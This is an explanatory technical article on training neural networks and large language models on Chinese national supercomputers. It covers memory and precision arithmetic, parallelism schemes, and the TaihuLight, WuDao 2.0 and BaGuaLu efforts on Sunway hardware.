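# Training large AI models on Chinese national supercomputers

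## What supercomputers and AI training have in common, and where they differ

A supercomputer connects thousands of processors through a fast network so that they can work on a single calculation. The Chinese state has built some of the largest in the world, mainly for scientific simulation. Since about 2017, Chinese researchers have also tried to train neural networks on them, including large language models. These attempts have drawn attention outside computer science because the United States restricts the AI chips that China can buy, and Chinese engineers designed much of the hardware in these supercomputers.

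### The centres and their machines

A national supercomputing centre is a state-backed facility that runs large computers for science and engineering. The Ministry of Science and Technology approved the first, in Tianjin, in 2009. By 2019, Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou and Wuxi also had centres (Xinhua, *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China*, 2019), and other cities have joined since.

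The ministry, Jiangsu province and the city of Wuxi jointly funded Sunway TaihuLight, the machine that made the Wuxi centre famous, according to South China Morning Post's *China's blacklisted supercomputer organisations*. Data Center Dynamics put its cost at 1.8 billion yuan (about $270 million), including the building, research and software. TEDA, the development zone that houses the Tianjin centre, says the centre has roughly 6,000 clients, including research institutes, companies and government agencies. Typical work includes weather modelling, oil and gas exploration, engineering design and biomedicine.

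An AI computing centre (*zhisuan zhongxin*) is a state-backed data centre full of accelerators, which are chips specialised in the arithmetic of neural networks. Unlike a supercomputer, it is meant for training and running models rather than for high-precision simulation.

Most of the science machines belong to one of three lines. The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology develops the Sunway machines, including TaihuLight and its successor, the New Generation Sunway (also called OceanLight). The National University of Defense Technology develops the Tianhe machines, which run in Tianjin and Guangzhou among other places. Sugon, a server maker formerly called Dawning, builds the third line. The government had all three developers compete to design exascale machines, which perform 10^18 high-precision operations per second, according to The Next Platform. The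 plan was already to avoid US chips in 2016, according to Dongarra (2016).

Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes several of the centres and their suppliers. Separate US rules, known as AI chip controls, require a licence to ship chips above set performance limits to China, whoever the buyer is.

### Why a fast science machine may be a slow AI machine

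A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOPS means floating-point operations per second; one PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOPS and one EFLOPS is 10^18. The amount of hardware an operation needs depends on how many bits each number occupies. FP64 uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, FP32 keeps about seven, and FP16 a little over three. BF16 also uses 16 bits, but it keeps fewer digits than FP16 in exchange for a much wider range, so it can represent very small values that FP16 would round to zero.

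Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) explain in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that simulations in physics, chemistry and biology need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, while machine learning needs only 32 bits and increasingly uses fewer. A rounding error in a climate model can grow over millions of time steps, but training tolerates such errors better because each update is already a small, noisy correction. Most developers therefore use mixed precision, which *GoCkpt* (2025) describes as doing the large matrix multiplications in 16 bits and keeping the values that are sensitive to rounding in FP32.

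Peak performance is the speed that the hardware could reach on paper. Sustained performance is the speed that a program did reach, and utilisation is sustained performance divided by peak performance at the same precision. The gap can be enormous. TaihuLight has an FP64 peak of 125.4 PFLOPS. It reached 93 PFLOPS on High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves one huge system of linear equations, and 0.37 PFLOPS on HPCG, a test that depends mostly on moving data, by the figures in Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*. Utilisation on one and the same machine was thus 74% or 0.3%. (Press reports sometimes give the 93 as the peak.)

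The TOP500 list, the standard ranking of supercomputers, ranks machines by their FP64 speed on the HPL benchmark. A related benchmark, HPL-MxP, solves the same kind of system but does most of the work in lower precision, then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, the Shenzhen centre's exascale machine, leads on HPL but comes fourth on HPL-MxP, where it runs only 3.6 times as fast as on HPL. El Capitan in the United States runs 9.2 times as fast and takes first place. LineShine's smaller gain is mostly due to its processor, whose peak speed doubles each time the numbers halve in width, so FP16 runs at just four times the speed of FP64. Designers of AI accelerators devote far more of the chip to low-precision matrix units, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation is even slower at FP64 than the Hopper generation before it.

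HPL-MxP is only a rough guide to training. Lockwood points out in *HPL-MxP* that a high score may reflect nothing more than a large ratio of low-precision to high-precision speed. That ratio helps an AI developer, but solving one system of equations is much simpler than training a model for weeks.

### One training step

A language model is mostly a stack of layers, each made of large matrices of numbers called weights or parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats the same step many thousands of times:

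1. In the forward pass, a batch of tokens goes through the layers and the model predicts each next token. A number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The intermediate results of the layers, called activations, stay in memory.
2. In the backward pass, the computation runs from the last layer to the first. It uses the activations to work out a gradient for every weight: how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
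3. In the gradient exchange, processors that handled different parts of the batch combine their gradients.
4. In the optimiser update, every weight changes a little. Adam, a very common optimiser, keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and sets the size of the change from them.

All this takes much more memory than the finished model does. The usual count comes from Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, and Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, applies it to a model with 70 billion parameters:

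| In memory | Format | Bytes per parameter | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | FP16 | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients | FP16 | 2 | 140 GB |
| Optimiser state: precise copy of the weights | FP32 | 4 | 280 GB |
| Optimiser state: Adam's two averages | FP32 | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total before activations | | 16 | 1,120 GB |

That would fill fourteen 80 GB accelerators. The number of bytes per parameter varies with the recipe. It is 12 in *MegaTrain* (2026), which leaves out the FP32 copy of the weights, and 18 in *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025), which keeps gradients in FP32.

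Activations take up additional memory, which grows with the batch size and the length of the texts. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues put weights, gradients and optimiser state at 24 GB, and activations at about 60 GB for a batch of 32 texts of roughly a thousand tokens each. Engineers can discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass, which in this example cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds about a third more computation. *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) notes that the optimiser state takes up a large part of the memory when batches are small, but activations can account for nearly all of it when batches are large.

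### Sharing the work among four processors

In data parallelism, each processor holds a full copy of the model's weights and works on part of the batch. With four processors and a batch of eight texts, each processor works on two texts. For one weight, they might compute gradients of 4, 8, 0 and 4. A communication step called All-Reduce sums these gradients and sends the total, 16, to every processor. Each processor then divides the total by four and applies the same average gradient of 4, so all four copies of the model stay identical.

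The main problem is the amount of data. In the common ring version of All-Reduce, each of N processors sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradients. With four processors that is 1.5 times, or 210 GB per processor at each step for the 70-billion-parameter model. Data parallelism also saves no memory, since every processor stores everything. ZeRO, a method by Rajbhandari and colleagues, splits the stored values among the processors and fetches weights when a layer needs them. Mehta calculates that eight processors then hold 140 GB each instead of 1,120 GB, but traffic is 1.5 times as high.

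A mixture of experts (MoE) is a model in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. In expert parallelism, each processor holds some of the experts. If processors A to D each hold one expert and start with four tokens, the router might assign one of A's tokens to A's own expert, two to B's and one to D's. A then sends those three tokens to B and D, while the other processors send theirs. In this exchange, called All-to-All, each processor can send different data to every other. After the experts process the tokens, a second All-to-All returns the results to the processors the tokens came from. The backward pass needs both exchanges again.

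All-to-All is harder to overlap with computation than All-Reduce. Processors can send the gradients of the last layers while the backward pass is still working on earlier ones, but an expert cannot start on a token until it arrives. Uneven routing adds to the delay. If ten of the sixteen tokens go to B, the other three processors finish their six and wait. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers commonly add a penalty to the loss that pushes the router towards an even spread. Large MoE runs combine the two schemes, with copies of the ordinary layers on many processors and the experts spread out.

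### What training costs

Training a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. How To Scale Your Model derives the factor of 6 in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* by counting the operations for each weight and token. The forward pass takes 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4 FLOP, 2 to find the weight's gradient and 2 to pass the error to the layer below. The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which are a small share of the total unless the texts are very long. For an MoE, only the active parameters count, meaning those used for a given token. *MoRE* (2026) applies the same factor of 6 to them.

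Training a dense model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text requires 6 × 7×10^9 × 10^12, or 4.2×10^22 FLOP. A machine with a 16-bit peak of 1 EFLOPS would take about 29 hours at 40% utilisation and almost ten days at 5%.

An MoE with 70 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active, needs about the same 4.2×10^22 FLOP to train on the same text, but ten times the memory for weights, gradients and optimiser state. The parameter count of an MoE in a supercomputer announcement therefore mostly reflects how much memory the machine had. Researchers can run a trillion-parameter model for a few steps and stop. Whether the model becomes useful depends on how many tokens they train it on.

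### Four demands on the machine

How well a scientific supercomputer trains models depends on its low-precision arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network and software. Measurements by Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *LifeTrain* illustrate all four on the MT-3000, a processor from the Tianhe line. Each MT-3000 contains several clusters of small cores, and one cluster has an FP16 peak of about 8.1 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second). Lu and colleagues consider that high, and the processor's weaknesses lie in areas other than peak arithmetic speed.

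A cluster can read its main memory at only about 30 GB per second, so it must do some 270 operations on each byte it fetches to avoid sitting idle. LineShine's processor needs about 60 operations per byte because it has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the processor. Multiplying large matrices can reach even 270 operations per byte, because the arithmetic grows with the cube of the matrix size and the data only with the square. The optimiser update does only a handful of operations on each value, so it cannot reach that figure. Memory capacity is also tight. The 20 GB available for training on each cluster would hold 1.25 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, with no room for activations.

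Supercomputers usually have good networks, because simulations, like AI training, exchange data constantly. Links inside a node, one of the thousands of computers that make up the machine, are still faster than links between nodes. On the New Generation Sunway, 256 nodes form a supernode with full bandwidth among them. AI hardware makers build rack-scale systems, cabinets of tightly linked accelerators, for the same purpose. Engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic on the fast links and overlap the rest with computation, as Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* also advises. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split the layers of a 40-billion-parameter model across two Nvidia servers, each GPU (the chip type that most AI developers use) ran at less than 5% of its peak. Bandwidth between MT-3000 clusters is about 3.7 GB per second, so an All-Reduce for a model of just one billion parameters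 would take about a second.

Training a large AI model on a supercomputer can take a lot of software work, even when the machine runs the standard AI programs. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, can run them because it has Nvidia chips, but its staff still had plenty to fix when they trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on up to 4,096 GPUs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes erratic speeds, which the staff traced to interactions among drivers, operating system, network and storage. They moved the training data to faster disks and wrote custom code for one of the model's functions. The main run took about three months and over 6 million GPU hours, and the model was released.

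Lu and colleagues had to work at a much lower level, writing their own FP16 matrix multiplication for the MT-3000 and rescheduling the whole training step around its slow links. This made training up to 1.35 times as fast as GPU-style methods adapted to the chip. On 1,024 clusters, a 7-billion-parameter model then processed about 112,800 tokens per second. That is about 4.7 PFLOPS by the factor-of-6 rule, or a little over half of the FP16 peak, which is respectable utilisation. But training on a trillion tokens at this speed would take more than three months, and they checked that the model was learning correctly on a run of about one billion.

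## The first deep-learning work on Sunway TaihuLight, 2017 to 2021

The engineers who first trained neural networks on Sunway TaihuLight ran into memory, networking and software problems that later teams met again on newer Chinese machines. TaihuLight entered service in 2016, and its early users trained image-recognition networks that are tiny by present standards. WuDao 2.0, a language model announced in 2021, is also long out of date.

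### The TaihuLight processor

TaihuLight has 40,960 nodes, each with one Chinese-designed SW26010 processor. The processor has 260 cores in four groups. In each group, one core manages the work and the other 64, which form an 8-by-8 grid, do nearly all the arithmetic. Each of these 64 cores has just 64 KB of fast local memory, and programmers must write code to copy each block of data in and out of it. Most processors instead have caches, where the hardware decides which data to keep close to a core.

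The SW26010 processor has slow main memory. *swDNN* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2017) puts the whole processor's bandwidth at 144 GB per second, against 480 GB per second for Nvidia's K80, a GPU with similar FP64 speed. Lower precision also doesn't raise the SW26010's peak speed, which is about 3 TFLOPS in both FP64 and FP32, and the processor has no faster 16-bit mode.

A core group on the SW26010 has to do about 26 operations on each byte it fetches to avoid sitting idle. This is much easier to reach than the 270 operations required on the Tianhe line's MT-3000, but only because the SW26010 computes much more slowly while fetching data at almost the same rate.

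### swDNN: fitting convolution into 64 KB

Fang and Fu's team, from Tsinghua University and the Wuxi centre, started with convolution, which takes over 90% of the computing time in most image-recognition networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. The image usually has multiple channels (three for colour in the first layer, often hundreds in deeper layers), and every output channel depends on every input channel.

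A straightforward convolution program uses seven nested loops that read data directly from main memory. Fang and colleagues calculated that a core group would need 139 GB per second to run this program at peak speed, but direct reads supply 8 GB per second. They estimated that the program would reach 0.32% of peak speed.

Their library, swDNN, turns the convolution into multiplications of small matrices:

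1. The 64 cores copy a block of image data and filters into their local memories in large transfers. Each core takes a different 64th of the block, so no value occupies space twice.
2. One column of cores broadcasts its filter data along the rows of the grid, and one row broadcasts its image data down the columns. Every core multiplies the two pieces it now has and adds the product to its own part of the output.
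3. The next column and row do the same. After eight rounds every core has finished its part of the output for that block.

The next block of data loads while the cores work on the current one. Each core broadcasts the data it fetches to the others in its row or column, which cuts the demand on main memory by almost a factor of ten. The team also reordered the machine instructions by hand because the Sunway compiler could not do it well enough. This cut the innermost loop from 26 clock cycles to 17, 16 of which do useful arithmetic.

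The swDNN library reached 1.6 TFLOPS on one processor, or 54% of peak. Over more than 100 layer shapes, it was between 1.91 and 9.75 times as fast as an Nvidia K40m running cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks. The comparison was in FP64, which developers hardly ever use for training. The K40m, a 2013 product, has an FP64 peak of only 1.43 TFLOPS, which is below the speed swDNN reached. In FP32 the GPU's peak is three times as high. *Optimizing convolutional neural networks on the sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Sunway processor had nearly half the speed of the K40m in FP32. Later work improved the convolution code, and *Efficient Processing of Convolutional Neural Networks on SW26010* reports over 2.4 TFLOPS in FP64, or 81% of peak.

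### swCaffe: training on 1,024 nodes

Besides convolution, training a whole network requires a framework, the software that runs all the layers forwards and backwards and updates the weights. In *swCaffe*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2019) rebuilt Caffe, a popular open-source framework of the time, for TaihuLight. They trained in FP32, but the cores can broadcast only FP64 values to each other, so the software had to convert numbers to FP64 for every broadcast and back afterwards.

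The framework has two ways of doing a convolution, the swDNN method and an older one that first copies the image patches into a single large matrix. It times both in the first two training steps and keeps the faster one. Both are inefficient in a network's first layers, where the image has few channels and the matrices are too narrow to keep the cores busy. In VGG-16, a standard image network, the forward pass ran at less than 1% of a core group's peak in the first layer and reached 56% in some of the middle layers.

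Fang and colleagues then measured training speed on five networks, in images per second:

| Network | 12-core Intel CPU | Nvidia K40m | One SW26010 | SW26010 relative to K40m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 12.0 | 79.3 | 94.2 | 119% |
| VGG-16 | 1.1 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 45% |
| VGG-19 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 49% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 25.5 | 5.6 | 22% |
| GoogleNet | 4.9 | 66.1 | 15.0 | 23% |

AlexNet is the exception because it needs so little computation per image that the GPU spent over 40% of its time waiting for data from the host computer's memory. The Sunway cores avoid this wait because they read main memory directly. The more modern ResNet-50 and GoogleNet have narrower layers and were slowed most by the slow memory.

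The team used data parallelism to train across many nodes, summing the gradients with an All-Reduce after each backward pass. The ring version of All-Reduce needs about as many rounds of messages as there are nodes, and on TaihuLight's network each message takes a long time to start. The team instead used a scheme that needs only 20 rounds for 1,024 nodes. In the first ten rounds, each node swaps half of its gradients with one partner, then a quarter with another, and so on, until it holds the total for 1/1,024 of the gradients. The next ten rounds reverse the order of the exchanges to send the totals to every node.

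The biggest swaps ran over the slowest links. TaihuLight's nodes are grouped into supernodes of 256, and when all of them communicate across supernodes at once, each gets about a quarter of its normal bandwidth. Under the usual numbering, partners in the first rounds, which have the biggest swaps, sit in different supernodes. The team renumbered the nodes so that consecutive numbers go to different supernodes in turn. This keeps the big swaps inside a supernode, and only the last, smallest ones cross between supernodes. By the team's formula, on 1,024 nodes this cuts the traffic between supernodes from three quarters of the gradient data to about 0.3% in each half of the exchange.

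Reading the training images was also a bottleneck. TaihuLight's file system normally puts a whole file on one disk array, so hundreds of nodes would have read from the same array at once. The team spread the data over 32 arrays instead.

On 1,024 nodes, ResNet-50 trained up to 928 times as fast as on one, processing roughly 5,200 images per second, or about as many as 200 K40m cards with perfect scaling. AlexNet has more than twice as much gradient data and much less computation to overlap with communication, so it ran only 410 to 715 times as fast, depending on the batch size, and spent up to 60% of its time on communication. The scaling was good, but 1,024 nodes are only 2.5% of TaihuLight, and ResNet-50 has less than 100 MB of gradients to exchange, compared with 140 GB for the 70-billion-parameter language model used as an example earlier. The experiments also measured only speed, not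 the accuracy of the trained networks.

### FastMoE and WuDao 2.0

On 1 June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that works closely with Tsinghua, announced WuDao 2.0. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 and slightly more than Google's Switch Transformer, according to Hua's (2021) Science and Technology Daily article *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*. Like Switch Transformer, it was a mixture-of-experts model.

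BAAI credited the model's size to FastMoE, its software for training mixture-of-experts models. Google's equivalent depended on Google's own chips. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021) wrote FastMoE for PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, and published the code in March. Before each All-to-All, the processors exchange counts of the tokens they are about to send, so that the receivers can set aside the right amount of memory. FastMoE then gathers all the tokens for one expert into a single matrix. Simpler PyTorch code had reached less than 5% of a GPU's peak speed.

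In the published tests, He and colleagues had only eight Nvidia V100 GPUs, and going from two GPUs to eight raised throughput only from 10 to 25 TFLOPS. They also trained a 12-layer language model with 96 experts per layer for 70 hours. Each step took about three times as long as in an ordinary model with the same amount of arithmetic per token, yet the mixture of experts reached a lower loss in the same time. The software could not yet balance the load among experts, but the version behind WuDao 2.0 could, according to the launch text reposted on the developer site SegmentFault. In January 2022 *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), a paper on a rival system, noted that results for large-scale training with FastMoE were still not available.

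The public code could not have trained anything on a Sunway machine, because it relies on Nvidia's programming platform and communication library. Neither Hua's report nor the launch text names the hardware behind the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. The best evidence comes from Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, in an interview with the podcast Eye on A.I. (2022), which *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* reproduces. Asked whether the team trained on the Sunway supercomputer, Tang said yes, and added that models of 10 and 100 billion parameters ran on "a normal architecture", which presumably means GPUs. Putting Tang's answers together with the other accounts gives this picture:

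| Part of the project | Hardware | Status by January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75-trillion-parameter model | Sunway | Partner companies had copies on hard disks; no public access |
| 100-trillion-parameter trial, June 2021 | A supercomputer, probably Sunway | Stopped before the model converged |
| Models of about 10 and 100 billion parameters | Probably GPUs | BAAI had published more than 20 WuDao models, with public access to smaller ones |
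| FastMoE for PyTorch | Nvidia GPUs | Open source |
| Code for the supercomputer | Sunway | Not open |

Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* describes a WuDao model with 198 billion parameters that needed 320 GPUs.

It is less clear which Sunway machine Tang meant. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the 1.75-trillion-parameter model needs 28 TB of memory before activations, which fewer than 900 TaihuLight nodes could hold. A model with 100 trillion parameters needs 1,600 TB, more than the roughly 1,300 TB in all of TaihuLight. A training method that used less memory per parameter might just have made it fit, but that trial more likely ran on the New Generation Sunway. Tang was open about the trial's purpose, saying, "We just proved that we have the ability to do that."

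The impressive test results in the launch text were for smaller models. GLM, a language model with 10 billion parameters, matched a Microsoft model with 17 billion, and CogView, which generates images from text, beat OpenAI's DALL-E on a standard test. Tang said the team had not compared WuDao with GPT-3, because it could not get access to GPT-3. There is good reason to believe that a Sunway machine ran a model of WuDao's size, but much less evidence of how good the model was.

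### What was missing

TaihuLight was too slow for large language models, even with excellent software. Training the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on a trillion tokens would occupy the entire machine for almost ten days at 40% utilisation. On the 1,024 nodes used in the swCaffe experiments, it would take more than a year. The machine lacked 16-bit arithmetic, so there was no easy way to speed this up, and sending gradients between nodes in FP32 also takes twice as much data as in a 16-bit format.

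Software written for one kind of network was hard to reuse for another. Fang's team had rewritten Caffe's layers one by one for image networks, just before researchers moved on to language models and PyTorch. *Towards Optimized Tensor Code Generation for Deep Learning on Sunway Many-Core Processor* (2019) describes an attempt to have a compiler generate such code. Nvidia's customers had less of this problem because the common frameworks already called cuDNN. BAAI kept its supercomputer code closed, so researchers elsewhere could not build on it or check how efficiently it ran.

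WuDao 2.0 also lacked a public training record. Tang described a 4.9 TB data set, including 2 TB of images, but did not say how much of it the largest model had processed, how long the run took or what loss it reached. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the team fully trained the model.

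## How BaGuaLu fitted a model to the New Generation Sunway

WuDao 2.0 has no public training record, but some of the people who worked on it later published a detailed account of training models on a Sunway machine. *BaGuaLu* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022), a paper for the PPoPP conference on parallel programming, describes running mixture-of-experts models on 96,000 nodes of the New Generation Sunway. Tang Jie, who led WuDao, co-wrote the paper. The name BaGuaLu means "eight-trigram furnace", after an alchemist's furnace in the novel *Journey to the West*.

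The BaGuaLu team had to use a machine that others had designed for simulation, so nearly all of the team's contribution is software. A companion article, *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2022), lists four main problems: how to split the work, how to store the data, which number formats to use and how to keep the load even.

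### The machine and its processor

Each node has one SW26010-Pro processor with 390 cores in six groups. As on TaihuLight, one core in each group manages the work and the other 64, arranged in an 8-by-8 grid, do the arithmetic. According to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made the processor using a 14-nanometre process, which was several years behind the most advanced chips of the time.

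Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer*, compare the new processor with the old one. The table adds the 16-bit speed and main memory:

| | SW26010 (TaihuLight) | SW26010-Pro (New Generation Sunway) |
|---|---|---|
| Core groups | 4 | 6 |
| FP64 peak | 3.1 TFLOPS | 14.03 TFLOPS |
| 16-bit peak | No faster 16-bit mode | 55.30 TFLOPS |
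| Main memory | 32 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | About 140 GB/s | 307 GB/s |
| Local memory per computing core | 64 KB | 256 KB, part of which can serve as a cache |
| Data exchange between cores | Within a row or column | Between any two cores of a group |

The most important change for AI is the 16-bit mode, which supports both FP16 and BF16. The computing cores run at 2.25 GHz, according to TechSpot's *Sunway SW26010-Pro is China's most powerful supercomputer chip to date*. Each does 16 FP64 operations per clock cycle, so the 384 computing cores together reach 13.8 TFLOPS, and the six management cores add about 0.2 TFLOPS. In 16-bit formats, each computing core does 64 operations per cycle, which gives the 55.30 TFLOPS.

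The BaGuaLu paper gives an FP32 peak no higher than its FP64 peak. The reference page *New Sunway* also lists a published FP32 peak of 27.6 TFLOPS, twice the BaGuaLu figure. The BaGuaLu figure agrees with the one in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which describes a quantum-circuit simulation that ran in FP32 on 107,520 nodes.

Memory improved much less than arithmetic speed. To stay busy, the processor has to do about 46 operations per byte fetched in FP64, roughly twice as many as TaihuLight's processor, and 180 in FP16. Liu and colleagues call the machine's memory capacity "relatively modest" beside its computing power. On the data-heavy HPCG benchmark, Zhu and colleagues reached 5.91 PFLOPS with 108,960 nodes, less than 0.4% of peak. Slow memory also holds back the optimiser update in training.

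The network has a similar imbalance. *Scaling Graph Traversal to 281 Trillion Edges with 40 Million Cores* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that each processor has a 200-gigabit-per-second link, or 25 GB per second. The 256 nodes of a supernode can all communicate with each other at full speed. The network between supernodes has only 3/16 of that capacity, so each node gets about 4.7 GB per second when every node sends data to other supernodes at once.

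Publications differ on the machine's location and node count. The Next Platform places it at the Wuxi centre, while *New Sunway* says it may be in Qingdao. Published node counts range from 102,400 to 108,960, so the 96,000 nodes BaGuaLu used were most of the machine but probably not all of it.

### One process per node

A process is a running copy of a program with its own section of memory. Programmers on this machine often start one process for each core group. Zhu and colleagues, for example, ran six processes on every node, 653,760 in total. This arrangement keeps each core group close to its own data but limits each process to 16 GB of memory.

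At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a process with 16 GB of memory could hold only a billion parameters, with no room for activations. If the six processes on a node used data parallelism, each would also store its own copy of the same weights. BaGuaLu instead ran a single process per node, which could use all 96 GB and keep one copy of the weights for all six core groups.

Running fewer processes per node also makes All-to-All faster. With six processes on each node, any two nodes have 36 pairs of processes that may need to exchange data. With one process per node, there is only one pair, so the program can send one large message instead of 36 small ones. Sending fewer messages matters with 96,000 nodes because each message takes some time to start, however little data it carries.

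Other teams made similar choices. The quantum simulation in *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments with exact and fast tensor network contraction* (2022) also ran one process per processor to give each process 96 GB of memory. Engineers from the machine's developer and Tsinghua later combined the core groups for the HPL-MxP benchmark. Semiconductor Engineering's *The 40-Million-Core Sunway Supercomputer* reports that this eliminated up to 60% of the communication between chips.

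### Reading memory through the diagonal cores

Running one process per node created a memory access problem. Each of the processor's six core groups has its own memory controller, and a ring network connects the groups, as *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* (2021) describes. If a process spreads its data evenly over the 96 GB, five out of six reads have to travel around the ring to another group's memory.

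The BaGuaLu team measured a load bandwidth of only 0.24 GB per second when hundreds of cores each sent small requests. At that speed, reading the FP16 weights of a billion-parameter model would take more than eight seconds. Large block transfers are much faster, which Cao and colleagues measured at up to 249 GB per second for the whole chip.

The team solved this by letting only some of the cores read main memory. Co-author Zheng Weimin explained the method in a 2023 talk, which the Guiyang Daily reported (谢 and 张, 2023). In each 8-by-8 grid, the eight cores on the diagonal merge the memory requests of their rows, fetch the data in larger blocks, and pass each core its part. As a result, 48 cores across the processor send requests to the ring instead of 384.

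The extra step between cores adds little time. The cores of a group can exchange data at more than 800 GB per second in total, while the group reads its main memory at 51.2 GB per second, according to *Lifetime-based Optimization for Simulating Quantum Circuits on a New Sunway Supercomputer* (2022). The diagonal is convenient because it has exactly one core in each row and column, which presumably keeps the eight cores from competing for the same paths.

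Load bandwidth rose a thousandfold, to 240 GB per second, which is 78% of the theoretical maximum and almost equal to the best block-transfer speed that Cao and colleagues measured. The gain was so large mainly because the simple method suits this chip badly. The final speed is still low for a processor with 55 TFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic.

### MoDa: which traffic should cross between supernodes

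BaGuaLu combines data parallelism and expert parallelism in a scheme called MoDa. Nodes that hold copies of the same experts must add up their gradients with an All-Reduce, while nodes with different experts exchange tokens in an All-to-All. The team had to decide which of these exchanges should stay inside a supernode, where bandwidth is more than five times as high as between supernodes.

The obvious choice is to keep All-to-All inside. It happens several times in every mixture-of-experts layer, and the experts cannot start until their tokens arrive. The team did the opposite. In MoDa, nodes within a supernode hold copies of the same experts, so All-Reduce stays inside, and tokens travel to experts in other supernodes. (The paper's passage on saving checkpoints describes the placement the other way round, but its derivation and its performance test both have All-Reduce inside.)

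The team justified this choice with latency formulas for the two exchanges. The main point is that the slower links should carry the smaller amount of data, which a simplified calculation can show. Suppose that:

- each token is a list of *h* numbers, and each expert consists of two matrices with 4*h*² weights each, a common design;
- each node holds one expert per layer and processes *T* tokens per training step, each of which goes to one expert;
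- all the numbers that the nodes exchange occupy 16 bits, or two bytes.

An expert then has 8*h*² weights and 16*h*² bytes of gradients. In a ring All-Reduce, each node sends about twice the size of the gradients, or 32*h*² bytes per layer.

Each layer needs four All-to-All token exchanges per step, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each exchange moves up to 2*Th* bytes per node, so the four together move up to 8*Th* bytes per node.

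If *B* is the bandwidth inside a supernode, the bandwidth between supernodes is 3*B*/16. The communication time per layer is therefore:

- with All-Reduce inside and All-to-All across: 32*h*²/*B* + (16/3) × 8*Th*/*B*
- with All-to-All inside and All-Reduce across: (16/3) × 32*h*²/*B* + 8*Th*/*B*

The MoDa placement is faster when 32*h*² is larger than 8*Th*, that is, when *T*, the number of tokens per node, is smaller than 4*h*. For layers with *h* = 4,096, the limit is 16,384 tokens.

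With 4,096 tokens per node and eight such layers, each node has about 1.07 billion expert parameters. These are example values, not BaGuaLu's settings, and they give the following times per training step:

| Placement | All-Reduce | All-to-All | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoDa: All-Reduce inside supernodes | 0.17 s | 0.23 s | 0.40 s |
| Reverse: All-to-All inside supernodes | 0.92 s | 0.04 s | 0.96 s |

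With so many nodes, the number of tokens per node has to stay small. At 16,384 tokens on each of 96,000 nodes, a single training step would process almost 1.6 billion tokens. Training on a trillion tokens would then allow only about 640 weight updates, far too few for normal training.

Memory is another reason to send tokens across supernodes. A supernode has about 24.6 TB of memory, but the 14.5-trillion-parameter model that the team trained would need 29 TB for its 16-bit weights alone. No supernode could have held all its experts, so some tokens had to go to other supernodes. Larger models also leave room for fewer copies of each expert, and when each expert has only one copy, there are no expert gradients to combine.

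The simplified calculation leaves out the overlap of communication with computation, which is easier to achieve for All-Reduce than for All-to-All. If a program could hide the whole All-Reduce behind computation, keeping All-to-All inside the supernode would be faster after all. The team's measurements are therefore better evidence than the formulas. BaGuaLu reached 386 PFLOPS with MoDa and 235 PFLOPS with the alternative, a speedup of 1.64, which matches the "up to 1.6 times" Zheng gave in his talk.

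Current practice on GPUs is the reverse of MoDa. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) keeps expert traffic on NVLink, the company's fast connection between nearby GPUs, where possible, because bandwidth drops about tenfold outside it. Without optimisation, All-to-All can take up to 60% of the training time of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose experts span many nodes.

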